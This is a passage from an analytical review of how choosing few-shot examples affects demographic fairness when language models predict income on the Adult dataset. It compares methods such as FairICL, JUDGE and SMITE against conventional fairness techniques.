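Comparing two combinations gives a stronger argument than comparing one with the zero-shot prompt, because adding any examples changes several things at once, and most of those things stay the same from one combination to another.

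The experiment never varies the group share for a given person, so it shows that large changes are possible without changing the share, but not that the share has no effect. It also leaves open whether the examples need to be of the same sex as the person. Similar people of either sex might have worked just as well, in which case a woman's prompt could include men with jobs and qualifications like hers. Testing this would require separating similarity in sex from similarity in other traits, which the method combines.

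Supporters of minority-only prompts could also point out that every woman in this experiment received one. But each woman received such prompts at label shares of both 0.1 and 0.9, and the rate at which the model selected women depended on the label share.

More recent work on small models also suggests that prompt design can matter a great deal. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared Black and white people in Adult, using three models of one or two billion parameters. They tried random examples, balanced examples, an instruction to ignore race, and removing race from the data. Across Adult and two other datasets, the results were so sensitive to these choices that the researchers doubted whether such tests could isolate a bias in the model itself. They did not choose examples by similarity, so their results support only the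 general point about prompt design.

### Choosing the combination on the test set

The scores in the table above are probably somewhat too favorable. Cherepanova and colleagues picked the best combinations using accuracy on a separate set of 50 people with known incomes, but demographic parity on the test set itself. Choosing among 36 settings this way favors those that scored well on the test set partly by chance.

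If a sample of 1,000 people from Adult includes about 330 women, and a model selects a quarter of each sex, a rough calculation shows that chance alone would typically move the parity ratio by about 0.1. That is too small to explain Mistral 7B's rise from 0.36 to 0.93, but it could easily explain a difference between 0.93 and 0.85, so a new sample might well fall short of the 0.9 that the researchers required.

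Cherepanova and colleagues have a reasonable defence, because demographic parity can be measured without income labels. A bank with 1,000 applications on file could run all 36 combinations, count how many women and men each one selects, and choose on that basis. The parity it measured would be the parity those 1,000 people actually received. The defence doesn't work for a bank that decides on applications one at a time, because it would have to choose the label shares before seeing later applicants. Measuring accuracy is a problem in either case. With only 50 people to judge it by, a single mistake changes the score by two points, about as much as many of the differences the bank would be trying to detect.

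### Different prompts for women and men

The method also treats people differently because of their sex. If a woman and a man had the same age, job, education and working hours, the combination described earlier would put mostly high earners in her prompt and mostly low earners in his. If the model then selected her and rejected him, the cause could be the share of high earners that the designer had set for each sex.

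In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) describe a distinction from employment discrimination law. "Treatment disparity" means that a system formally treats members of a protected group differently. "Impact disparity" means that outcomes differ between groups, even if nobody intended it. Using separate label shares for each group reduces impact disparity by deliberately introducing treatment disparity. A lender might therefore face a legal challenge for using them even if they worked perfectly.

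The moral objection is that similar people should receive similar decisions. Cherepanova and colleagues raise this concern about another of their methods, in which the model revises its predictions in batches to even out selection rates. The concern also applies to separate label shares, though they don't raise it there.

The usual reply is that ignoring sex when making a decision doesn't avoid the problem. Lipton and colleagues studied methods that use sex during training to equalize outcomes, but not when making predictions. If other features are correlated with sex, these methods still treat women and men differently, though indirectly. They also discriminate within each sex and generally lose more accuracy for the same gain in parity. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) repeats one of their examples, in which a method achieves parity by giving weight to an irrelevant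 feature such as hair length. On Adult, such a method might favour anyone whose relationship is "Wife", which would help married women but not single women with the same jobs. Separate label shares at least apply to all women, and an auditor can see exactly what they are.

The reply is a good argument against pretending to ignore sex, but it does not make it lawful to treat men and women differently in the open, and it gives a rejected man no reason to accept his result. A designer worried about this could use the same label share for both sexes, as six of the 36 combinations do. But the method narrows the gap mainly by giving women a higher label share than men, so equal shares would remove much of its effect.

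## The case for searching for the right individual examples

Group share and label share describe the mix of people in a prompt, but not who those people are. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose four high-earning women and four lower-earning women from Adult's training data, and all of these prompts have a group share of 1 and a label share of 0.5. Supporters of searching argue that these prompts may lead to very different predictions, so a user should test some of them on people with known incomes and keep the examples that work best.

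Results for the balanced prompt give this view some support. Bhaila and colleagues put four people in each balanced prompt. With Meta's Llama 2 7B, accuracy averaged 63.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. When they instead drew four new people at random for each test person, which evens out good and bad draws, the standard deviation was 0.9 points. Both shares stayed at 0.5 in the balanced prompts, so the variation probably came from something else about the examples, such as who they were or their order. The larger Llama 2 13B was steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

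Bias can also vary a lot with the choice of examples. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues drew random examples for a different task, naming the emotion in a sentence about a woman or a man. For the emotion with the widest gap, OPT-6.7B's true positive rates for women and men differed by 0.18 on average and by 0.47 in the worst draw. They also found that selecting examples for high accuracy did not reliably keep bias low, so a search meant to improve fairness has to measure the gap as well.

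### Searching within a fixed mix

The method that Hu and colleagues built lets the user set the mix of the prompt and then looks for the best people to fill it:

1. Divide the training records into four subgroups: high-earning women, low-earning women, high-earning men and low-earning men.
2. Within each subgroup, run k-means, a standard procedure that sorts records into clusters around central points, and keep records that represent each cluster.
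3. Build trial prompts from these records and have the model predict the incomes of 60 validation people, whose real incomes the researchers know.
4. Score the examples on how accurate and how fair the predictions were, and favour the high scorers in the next round. This step is the "genetic" part, by analogy with natural selection.
5. After several rounds, fill the final prompt with high-scoring examples in the chosen group and label shares.

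The score balances accuracy against fairness using a weight, α, which Hu and colleagues set at 0.5 so that the two count equally. Dividing the records first also guarantees that the search considers high-earning women, who are rare.

On Adult, a prompt of eight women found this way gave an accuracy of 0.779 and a demographic parity gap of 0.066, compared with 0.748 and 0.152 for random choice. With randomly chosen women, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap had been 0.158, so filling a prompt with women was not enough to bring the gap near 0.066. This suggests that the choice of women matters a good deal.

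Supporters of minority-only prompts can still cite this result as partial evidence for their view, since all the examples came from the minority group. A user can combine the two approaches by limiting the examples to women and then searching for the best eight.

### Learning from data in which sex does not predict income

FairICL, a method from Bhaila and colleagues, starts by generating fictional people among whom being a man isn't linked to having a high income. This is meant to keep the search from picking examples that link the two.

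1. Pick an income label at random, with equal chances. Among the real people with that label, pick a value for the first attribute, then narrow the records to people with that value, pick a value for the second attribute, and so on. This preserves much of the real connection between, say, education and income.
2. Assign the invented person's sex at random. Then choose a relationship and marital status to fit the sex, since those columns can reveal it.
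3. Add ten new tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. (Tokens are the units of text that a model reads, usually words or parts of words.) Train only the numbers that represent these ten, on real and invented people together, so that placing them at the start of a prompt helps the model predict income.
4. For each real person in the training data, measure how probable the model finds the ten tokens after reading that person's description and income. Keep the 100 people with the highest probabilities.
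5. Draw four of those 100 at random for each test person.

Among the 30,000 invented people, equal in number to the real training records, about half of the men and half of the women were high earners. The tokens therefore come from a version of the task in which sex predicts income much less strongly, and the method searches for the real people who best fit that version.

Bhaila and colleagues tested the method on a balanced test set of 1,000 people. They also ran the same search with tokens trained only on real people:

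| Model | Examples | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 69.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 7B | Search, real data only | 70.0% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 7B | FairICL | 68.5% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | Random | 76.0% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 13B | Search, real data only | 77.5% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 13B | FairICL | 75.7% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

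The search on real data is a warning because it doubled the smaller model's gap and barely improved its accuracy. Adding the invented people reversed the effect on fairness but lowered accuracy by one or two points.

The near-zero gaps for the 7B model need some caution because they partly reflect gaps in opposite directions cancelling out. The paper doesn't take absolute values, and the equal opportunity gap has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04 over five runs. Five non-negative numbers with that mean couldn't vary that much, so some runs must have favoured women and others men. The 13B parity result is firmer, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

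The ten tokens may be more useful in the prompt itself than for finding examples. When the researchers put them directly into the 7B model's prompt, along with random examples, accuracy rose to 76.0%, over seven points higher than with FairICL, and the parity gap was 0.06. But this works only with the model that learned the tokens, whereas anyone can paste four chosen examples into a closed model's prompt.

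The paper does not report how many of the 100 chosen people were women.

### Adding one example at a time

A set of examples can have a different effect than its members do individually. *Let The Jury Decide* (Halim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents JUDGE, a method built around this idea. JUDGE is a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step without going back.

1. Choose a "jury" of 100 training records, 25 from each combination of sex and income. Within each combination, keep adding the person least like those already in it, so that the jury is varied.
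2. Use the same rule to cut the remaining records to 3% of their number. On Adult, this leaves somewhat under 900 candidates.
3. Put a single candidate in the prompt, ask the model to predict the income of every jury member, and score the result. Do this for every candidate and keep the best one.
4. Try each remaining candidate alongside the one already chosen, and keep the best pair. Continue until the prompt has five or ten examples.

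The score is

(1 − ω) × accuracy − ω × demographic parity gap

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. With ω at 0.7, a prompt with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.24 − 0.07 = 0.17. One with 75% accuracy and a gap of 0.02 scores 0.225 − 0.014 = 0.211, so the search would prefer it. Halim and colleagues recommend values around 0.7 to 0.8. (Their appendix at one point describes higher values as favouring accuracy, which contradicts the formula.)

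They tested JUDGE on four open models, alongside seven other ways of choosing or presenting examples, and these included both the clustering-genetic method and FairICL. The table shows accuracy and then the demographic parity gap on Adult, with five examples:

| Model | Random | Balanced | Clustering-genetic | FairICL | JUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.772 / 0.185 | 0.706 / 0.216 | 0.795 / 0.097 | 0.764 / 0.170 | 0.798 / 0.078 |
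| Mistral 7B | 0.709 / 0.201 | 0.594 / 0.230 | 0.752 / 0.132 | 0.761 / 0.151 | 0.767 / 0.101 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.754 / 0.394 | 0.701 / 0.482 | 0.755 / 0.233 | 0.753 / 0.318 | 0.769 / 0.177 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.745 / 0.215 | 0.708 / 0.245 | 0.762 / 0.111 | 0.743 / 0.192 | 0.771 / 0.096 |

JUDGE had the narrowest gap on all four models, and the clustering-genetic method had the second narrowest. Both methods test their examples on the model that will use them. The balanced prompt was less accurate than random examples and had a wider gap on every model, which suggests that getting the proportions right is not enough.

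These scores come from Adult's original test split, a natural test set on which perfect predictions would show a parity gap of about 0.20. Llama 3's gap of 0.185 with random examples was already close to the real income difference between the sexes, so a fall to 0.078 is not in itself an improvement. The equalized odds gap is better evidence of improvement. JUDGE reduced it from 0.191 to 0.049 on Llama 3 and from 0.423 to 0.101 on Gemma 2, so errors became more even between the sexes.

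The gains in accuracy look less impressive given that a model would be 76% accurate if it predicted that everyone was a low earner. JUDGE's accuracy on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen is only about one point higher.

With ten examples, JUDGE's gaps on Llama, Gemma and Qwen were almost the same as with five. The clustering-genetic method was less consistent. On Llama 3 its gap rose from 0.097 to 0.189, worse than the 0.133 for random choice, though the method still beat random choice on the other three models. Li and colleagues included the clustering-genetic method in their 2026 comparison and found that prompting methods generally did worse than conventional fairness methods.

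Halim and colleagues also tested whether the greedy steps were necessary. One variant used the five candidates that had scored best alone, and another used the best scorers from each combination of sex and income. On Adult, with Llama 3, the first variant was much less fair than the greedy search, and the second fell in between. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, both variants kept the gap fairly narrow but lost a lot of accuracy. Evidently, an example that works well alone can work badly next to others, so a user can't build a good prompt just by picking the examples that score best individually.

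The second variant did better on Adult, which suggests that proportions still have some influence. JUDGE doesn't limit the share of examples from each group, and the paper doesn't report how many of the chosen examples were women. If most of them were women on all four models, the search's success would also support minority-only prompts.

JUDGE avoids the objection to using different prompts for women and men because it gives everyone the same prompt. The designer still uses sex to choose the examples, but not to decide which ones a particular applicant gets.

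### A validation set for each batch

All of these searches choose their examples before they see the people whose incomes the model will predict. Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, argue that the validation people should resemble the test people, and since those change, the validation set should change with them. Their procedure handles 20 test people at a time:

1. For each test person, find the 15 most similar people of the same sex in the training data.
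2. Set aside the most similar one as a stand-in. The 20 stand-ins, whose incomes the researchers know, form the validation set for this batch.
3. Start a small set of examples for each test person, containing only the second most similar person.
4. Use each small set as a prompt to predict the incomes of all 20 stand-ins, and record its error. Then combine the 20 small sets into one prompt and record its error too.
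5. Add the next most similar person to whichever small set had the largest error. Repeat for ten rounds, and use the combined prompt that had the lowest error.

The error is

α × share of wrong predictions + (1 − α) × demographic parity gap

with α set at 0.5. The final prompt contains between 20 and 29 examples, or slightly fewer if two test people share a neighbour.

The first examples have the same share of women as the batch of test people, so if seven of the 20 test people are women, seven of the first 20 examples are too. That share can change later because new examples go to the set with the largest error, but the paper doesn't report the final share. The procedure doesn't deliberately favour women.

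The researchers tested 1,000 people from Adult on four models. Each cell again shows accuracy and then the parity gap:

| Model | Zero-shot | Random | Most similar people | SMITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.728 / 0.228 | 0.725 / 0.218 | 0.774 / 0.184 | 0.758 / 0.148 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.634 / 0.212 | 0.736 / 0.228 | 0.755 / 0.186 | 0.746 / 0.150 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.670 / 0.340 | 0.698 / 0.352 | 0.719 / 0.230 | 0.739 / 0.202 |
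| GPT-4o-mini | 0.711 / 0.302 | 0.740 / 0.172 | 0.735 / 0.162 | 0.740 / 0.133 |

The column for the most similar people provides a baseline for measuring the effect of the search, since that prompt uses each test person's nearest match without any testing. Searching narrowed the gap by about another 0.03 on every model. It lowered accuracy on Llama and Mixtral and raised it on the other two, so the paper's statement that SMITE performed best on both accuracy and the gap is too strong. For Gemini, most of the improvement came from similarity, which reduced the gap by 0.122, while the search reduced it by another 0.028.

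The paper highlights a fall in Llama's combined error from 0.246 with random examples to 0.148 with SMITE, but the second figure appears to be a mistake. The average of SMITE's share of wrong predictions (0.242) and its parity gap (0.148) is 0.195. That is still the lowest combined error for Llama, but only slightly below the 0.205 obtained by using the most similar people as examples.

Working in batches also makes the examples an applicant gets depend on who else is in her batch, so the model might predict a high income for her on Monday and a low one on Tuesday, even if nothing about her has changed. A lender that decides on applications one at a time couldn't use the method in this form.

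### What the search costs

The searches need far more work than choosing eight women at random. One can estimate how much from the papers' settings on Adult:

| Method | Work needed to find the examples | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering-genetic | 2,400 predictions if the search runs for ten rounds (10 × 60 people × 4 subgroups) | Once per model |
| FairICL | 300,000 training passes and 30,000 scoring passes through a 7B model | Once |
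| JUDGE | Roughly 440,000 predictions for five examples | Once per model |
| SMITE | About 210,000 predictions per 1,000 test people | For every new batch |

The figure for JUDGE covers a single search. Halim and colleagues also tuned the jury size and the weight ω, which had 13 possible values. They estimate that all their experiments, including those on rival methods, took well over a thousand hours on graphics processors, and they left out closed models such as GPT-4o because of the expense. SMITE needs less computing at first but repeats its search for each batch, so by this estimate it would need more than a single JUDGE search after about 2,100 people. Chhikara and colleagues acknowledge the longer running time as a limitation.

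Searches that need less computation may be possible. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) proposes DiSP, a method that draws random sets of examples, uses small helper models to predict whether each set will lead the large model to the right answer, and stops at the first promising set. DiSP aims at accuracy, and adapting it to fairness would take some work because the helpers judge whether a single answer is likely to be right, while a gap can only be measured across many people's answers. Another option is to filter the data before choosing examples. According to *Let The Jury Decide*, *On Demonstration Selection for Improving Fairness in Language Models* (2024) does this by discarding clusters of records that look biased, then picking balanced examples similar to each test person. In the JUDGE experiments with five examples, this method narrowed the gap on Adult for three models and widened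 it slightly for Qwen.

Searching also requires labelled data. JUDGE needs only 100 people in its jury, but the researchers tuned its settings on over 3,000 more people with known incomes, a tenth of Adult's training data. FairICL used 30,000 labelled records. An organisation with that many could train an ordinary logistic regression, which reaches 85% accuracy on Adult. Searching makes most sense for someone with a hundred or so labelled records, but its measurements are also least reliable with so few.

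### Fitting a very small validation set

If the 60 validation people in the clustering-genetic search include 30 women and 30 men, changing one prediction moves the parity gap by 0.033. If the model selects about half of each sex, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the 0.086 improvement the search achieved on test data. Among dozens of trial prompts, several would have a gap near zero on those 60 people by luck, and the search could not distinguish them from prompts that are really fairer.

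The 0.066 gap was measured on people who played no part in the search, so it is not an artifact of fitting the validation set too closely. Such overfitting does make a search choose worse examples than it could have, and a different 60 people might have led to a much less successful prompt. Repeated rounds help somewhat, since an example has to do well in several prompts to keep a high score.

Halim and colleagues varied the size of the jury from one person per combination of sex and income to 100. With Llama 3 on Adult, accuracy levelled off at five or ten people per combination. Fairness kept improving up to about 50, though most of the benefit came by 25. This makes sense because every jury member helps to measure accuracy, while the fairness gap depends on the difference between two smaller groups. By this standard, a jury of 60 people, or 15 per combination if the four are equal, is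 on the low side. On both Adult and ACSIncome, a varied jury also led to better prompts than a random one of the same size.

SMITE has the smallest validation set, with only 20 stand-ins. In a batch with seven women, changing the prediction for one woman moves the gap by 0.14, which is enough to change which prompt is selected. But the stand-ins closely resemble the test people, which is the method's main advantage, and errors in one batch may offset errors in others. SMITE consistently improves on using the most similar people as examples, which suggests that its selections are better than arbitrary, though the improvement is small for the amount of searching.

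### Using the same examples with another model

Reusing the results of one search across models would save a lot of computation. The best evidence that this is possible comes from FairICL, in which Bhaila and colleagues chose examples with Llama 2 7B and then used them with Llama 2 13B. The larger model's parity gap was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for random examples. But the two models belong to the same family and probably behave similarly in many ways.

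The JUDGE experiments tested FairICL on models from other developers. With five examples, it reduced the gap from 0.394 to 0.318 on Gemma 2 but only from 0.215 to 0.192 on Qwen 2.5. Halim and colleagues suggest that differences between models limit the method, because it learns its tokens with a Llama model. Another of their results also casts doubt on whether a method that helps one model will help others. Creating examples by copying those of men and changing the sex to female narrowed the gap on Gemma 2 but slightly widened it on Qwen 2.5.

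JUDGE avoids the problem by repeating the whole search for each model. Halim and colleagues did not test the five people chosen for Llama 3 in a prompt for Qwen, though this would have been simple and informative. If those five still beat random examples on Qwen, one search could serve many users. Otherwise, a company would have to search again whenever its supplier replaced the model.

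## The case that choosing examples is an unreliable remedy

Sceptics argue that users can't rely on any way of choosing examples, because a mix that narrows the gap for one dataset or model may widen it for another, and users can find out which only by testing. They also argue that conventional fairness methods, which adjust an ordinary classifier trained on all the data, work better. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, a 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, provides the largest body of evidence for both claims.

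### Sixteen examples on natural data

Li and colleagues tested eight ways of filling a prompt: random examples, flipped labels, the balanced prompt, the two minority-only prompts, and a clustering-genetic search within each of those last three mixes. Each prompt had 16 examples, twice as many as Hu and colleagues usually used. Li's team deleted records with missing values, randomly split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over three splits. For Adult, each split has about 36,000 people to choose examples from and about 9,000 to test. The test sets keep the groups' natural proportions, so the gaps are not directly comparable with those from balanced test sets, where the same methods usually look fairer.

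These are the results for sex, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.768 | 0.262 | 0.179 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.775 | 0.145 | 0.079 | 0.065 |
| Balanced | 0.780 | 0.156 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| Women only, label share 0.5 | 0.771 | 0.152 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| Women only, label share 1 | 0.797 | 0.128 | 0.057 | 0.048 |

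Adding examples narrowed the parity gap much more than choosing them did. Random examples narrowed it by 0.117. The best deliberate mix, 16 high-earning women, narrowed it by another 0.017, and the other two mixes had slightly wider gaps than random examples. The gap differed by only 0.004 between the balanced prompt and the women-only prompt with the same label share, less than the 0.011 difference for GPT-3.5-turbo.

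The prompt with 16 high-earning women gave the best score in every column, which supports using minority-only prompts. But the parity gap narrowed partly because the model predicted high income less often for everyone. The paper's recall figure averages the share of high earners and the share of low earners that the model labels correctly. Based on recall and accuracy, the model selected an estimated 30% of people as high earners when half the women in the prompt were high earners, and about 25% when all of them were. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's stayed at about 0.55. Random examples did slightly better on that measure, at about 0.58, and the zero-shot prompt did worst, at about 0.41.

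Surprisingly, a prompt full of high earners made GPT-4o-mini predict high income less often. With Llama 3 8B, Cherepanova and colleagues found that more high-income examples raised the selection rate. Their examples were people similar to the test person, which may explain the difference, but a user who had read only that paper would have expected GPT-4o-mini to predict high income more often.

### Race and other datasets

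The case for minority-only prompts is stronger for race. On Adult, the balanced prompt gave a parity gap of 0.151. Drawing all 16 examples from the racial minority narrowed the gap to 0.108 with a label share of 0.5 and to 0.076 with a label share of 1. Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.5% and 81.4%, respectively. The model again selected fewer people as the gap narrowed, but the ratio of selection rates also improved, from roughly 0.57 to 0.64 and 0.65. Group share seems to have had a real effect for race that it did not have for sex, in the same dataset and with the same model.

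Li and colleagues also used COMPAS, the reoffending data, and a dataset on credit-card default. The label share there counts the favourable outcome, which is not reoffending or not defaulting. The table shows the parity gap for all six tasks:

| Task | Zero-shot | Random | Balanced | Minority-only, label share 0.5 | Minority-only, label share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.152 | **0.128** |
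| Adult, race | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.108 | **0.076** |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.236 | 0.213 | **0.015** | 0.070 | 0.183 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.608 | **0.393** | 0.551 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| Credit, sex | 0.087 | **0.016** | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.080 |
| Credit, age | **0.018** | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.104 |

Four different prompts each rank first on at least one task. The balanced prompt almost eliminated the gap between the sexes on COMPAS but left a gap of 0.551 between racial groups. On the credit data, every kind of example narrowed the gap between the sexes but widened the gap between age groups. Random examples also lowered accuracy there from 77.9% to 64.4%.

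The strongest argument against relying on example choice is that Hu and colleagues' recommendation fails on four of the six tasks, and nothing about those four would have let a user predict the failure. The two tasks where it works both use the Adult dataset.

### GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen

GPT-4o-mini was already old by 2026, and a more capable model might make better use of its examples. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the Adult tests on four stronger models. For race, the results were as follows, with accuracy first and then the parity gap:

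| Model | Zero-shot | Random | Balanced | Minority-only, label share 0.5 | Minority-only, label share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.834 / 0.163 | 0.827 / 0.141 | 0.797 / 0.174 | 0.778 / 0.172 | 0.796 / 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.777 / 0.193 | 0.842 / 0.125 | 0.831 / 0.140 | 0.828 / 0.147 | 0.830 / 0.139 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.746 / 0.305 | 0.813 / 0.122 | 0.757 / 0.163 | 0.770 / 0.152 | 0.784 / 0.120 |
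| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 0.824 / 0.149 | 0.819 / 0.130 | 0.745 / 0.163 | 0.705 / 0.228 | 0.725 / 0.185 |

The balanced prompt was less accurate than random examples and had a wider gap on all four models. Filling it with minority examples while keeping the label share at 0.5 made almost no difference for GPT-5, changed the results slightly in opposite directions for Gemini and DeepSeek, and made Qwen's results much worse. GPT-4o-mini's clear improvement on this task therefore did not carry over to these models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking fared worst with minority-only prompts, even though it is the largest model in the comparison and reasons at length before answering.

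The prompt made up entirely of high-earning minority examples looks fairer when judged by errors instead of selection rates. Its average odds gap was smaller than that of random examples on every model, though the gap fell from 0.130 to 0.071 on GPT-5 and only from 0.104 to 0.099 on Qwen. Accuracy was also lower on every model, by about one point on Gemini and more than nine on Qwen. A user who cares about equal error rates might accept that trade-off on Gemini but is unlikely to on Qwen.

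GPT-5's results for sex show how much the examples' income labels can matter when the group share stays fixed. Its average odds gap was 0.227 with no examples, 0.160 with random ones and 0.151 with the balanced prompt. When all 16 examples were women, the gap rose to 0.243 if half were high earners and fell to 0.081 if all were. These were the widest and narrowest gaps of the five prompts, so advice to "include more women" would have been useless without specifying the share of high earners.

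### The clustering-genetic search on new data

Hu and colleagues' search had cut GPT-3.5-turbo's parity gap well below what random choice achieved. Li and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini within each of the three mixes. Each cell shows the parity gap and then the equal opportunity gap on Adult:

| Task and mix | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, balanced | 0.156 / 0.096 | 0.088 / 0.028 |
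| Sex, women only, label share 0.5 | 0.152 / 0.076 | 0.220 / 0.196 |
| Sex, women only, label share 1 | 0.128 / 0.057 | 0.132 / 0.136 |
| Race, balanced | 0.151 / 0.091 | 0.068 / 0.054 |
| Race, minority-only, label share 0.5 | 0.108 / 0.055 | 0.112 / 0.106 |
| Race, minority-only, label share 1 | 0.076 / 0.045 | 0.056 / 0.047 |

The search improved results for the balanced prompt and worsened them for the women-only prompts, particularly in how evenly the model identified high earners. In the original experiments, prompts that favoured the minority group had given the best results when the algorithm chose the examples. The new test shows that the original result is fragile, but it changed the model, the number of examples and the test data at once, so it can't show which of these changed the outcome.

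The successful balanced search also looks less impressive on inspection. Its parity gap is small because the model labelled few women or men as high earners. It selected roughly 5% of women and 14% of men, a ratio of 0.37, which is slightly worse than with no examples. Accuracy and recall imply that it labelled only about 11% of people as high earners, when 25% were. It found about 36% of the real high earners, compared with 64% for the ordinary balanced prompt. Accuracy still rose to 81.7% because most people in Adult are low earners.

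### Conventional methods

The other half of the sceptical case is that better tools already exist. Li and colleagues applied eight conventional fairness methods to four standard classifiers, which were logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Some of the methods alter the training data, some alter the training itself, and some change the finished classifier's answers. The table gives a selection of results for sex on Adult, averaged over the four classifiers where these are the models:

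| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with no fairness method | 0.849 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.086 |
| Average of eight conventional methods | 0.834 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| Average of eight prompting methods | 0.785 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned with FairMask | 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

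Across all six tasks, the conventional methods had parity gaps 48% smaller than those of the prompting methods, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. Their advantage was statistically significant in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance. The outcome was the same with the four stronger language models on Adult, where differences were significant in 46 of 56 comparisons.

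The averages are arguably unfair to prompting because the eight prompting methods include random examples, which nobody proposes as a remedy, and flipped labels, which are meant to mislead the model. Without those two, prompting's average accuracy for sex on Adult rises to 80.0% and its average parity gap falls to 0.146. Both figures are still worse than the averages for the conventional methods, but by less.

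The averages also don't compare the best methods of each kind, which are the ones a user would choose between. The balanced clustering-genetic search had gaps about as small as those of equalized odds post-processing, a method that changes some of a classifier's answers to bring the groups' true and false positive rates closer together. Accuracy was also similar, at 81.7% for the search and 82.6% for post-processing. But post-processing identified about 57% of the real high earners, compared with 36% for the search, so if the favourable answer were a loan, post-processing would give one to many more creditworthy people.

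The last row of the table, which covers fine-tuning, doesn't fully fit the paper's title. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, so it changes the parameters and can use every training record, while a prompt of 16 examples uses fewer than one in 2,000. Li and colleagues combined fine-tuning with FairMask, which rebalances the protected attribute in the data. On this task, the combination was more accurate and had a smaller equal opportunity gap than any of the conventional methods. It did less well on some other tasks, and over all six, fine-tuning had no statistically significant advantage in fairness over the conventional methods. It cost an average of $8.32 and took about an hour per task and method. Prompting's weak results therefore reflect how much less information a few examples contain than the whole training set, rather than an inability of language models to do this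 task.

### Small gaps from models that can't do the task

An unreliable remedy is worse if its failures look like successes. Tenorio and colleagues give an extreme case. Their small models are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in following instructions, and their test set was balanced by race and income. Here are the Adult results for two of the three, with accuracy, the parity gap and the equalized odds gap in each cell:

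| Prompt | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.0% / 0.00 / 0.00 | 50.0% / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Four random examples | 55.7% / 0.05 / 0.09 | 55.5% / 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Four balanced examples | 66.3% / 0.08 / 0.12 | 64.7% / 0.07 / 0.11 |
| Eight balanced examples | 60.1% / 0.07 / 0.09 | 57.7% / 0.01 / 0.03 |

Ranking these prompts by their gaps would favor the zero-shot prompt, which had no gap and exactly 50% accuracy. A model would get the same scores on this test set by giving everyone the same answer, since it would select either everyone or no one and its rates would be equal across groups. When Tenorio and colleagues looked at the predictions on COMPAS, where accuracy was also near 50%, they found that the models were giving everyone the same answer. The same explanation very probably holds for Adult.

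They describe examples as introducing racial bias into these models, which is true of the scores but makes the zero-shot model sound fairer than it was. The models distinguished between people only once they had examples, and some of those distinctions followed race. Doubling the balanced examples from four to eight cut Gemma 2's parity gap from 0.07 to 0.01 but also lowered its accuracy by seven points. Judged by the gap alone, this would look like a fairness gain, when the model had mostly moved back towards guessing. Accuracy alone is not a safe guide either, as Guo and colleagues found with emotion labels.

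The inconsistency also appears outside income prediction. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared methods of choosing examples on other language tasks and found that none was consistently best.

### Instructions and corrections

A user who can change only the prompt can still try an instruction. Chhikara and colleagues wrote several definitions of fairness into their prompts and compared Llama 70B, GPT-4 and Gemini. GPT-4 gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness. An instruction needs no labelled records, and the user can read exactly what she has asked for. But instructions can be unreliable too. In Cherepanova and colleagues' experiments, the best instruction matched chosen examples on two models and did much worse on a third. Telling the small base models in the table above to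 ignore race gave no consistent improvement, as one might expect, since they were never trained to follow instructions.

A model that sees one person at a time also can't check whether it is following an instruction about groups, such as to give women and men the high-income label equally often, because it has no record of its other answers. It can only give the label to women more often, or to men less often, by an amount the user doesn't control.

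Correcting the predictions afterwards gives her that control. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) feeds the language model's predicted probabilities into a small classifier and applies a conventional fairness algorithm to that classifier. The paper reports that this works for both closed and open models and outperforms fair classifiers trained from scratch on the original table.

This puts the language model's general knowledge and the fairness adjustment in separate steps, so changing the model does not necessarily require a new search for examples.

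*Fair-CCD* (2026) describes a third option, which works while the model is producing its answer. It runs the model with several altered contexts, compares the responses, and uses the differences to adjust the final answer. The paper reports consistently better fairness with no loss of accuracy. Both methods take more work than putting eight examples in a prompt, but neither depends on choosing the right examples.

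### When labelled records are scarce

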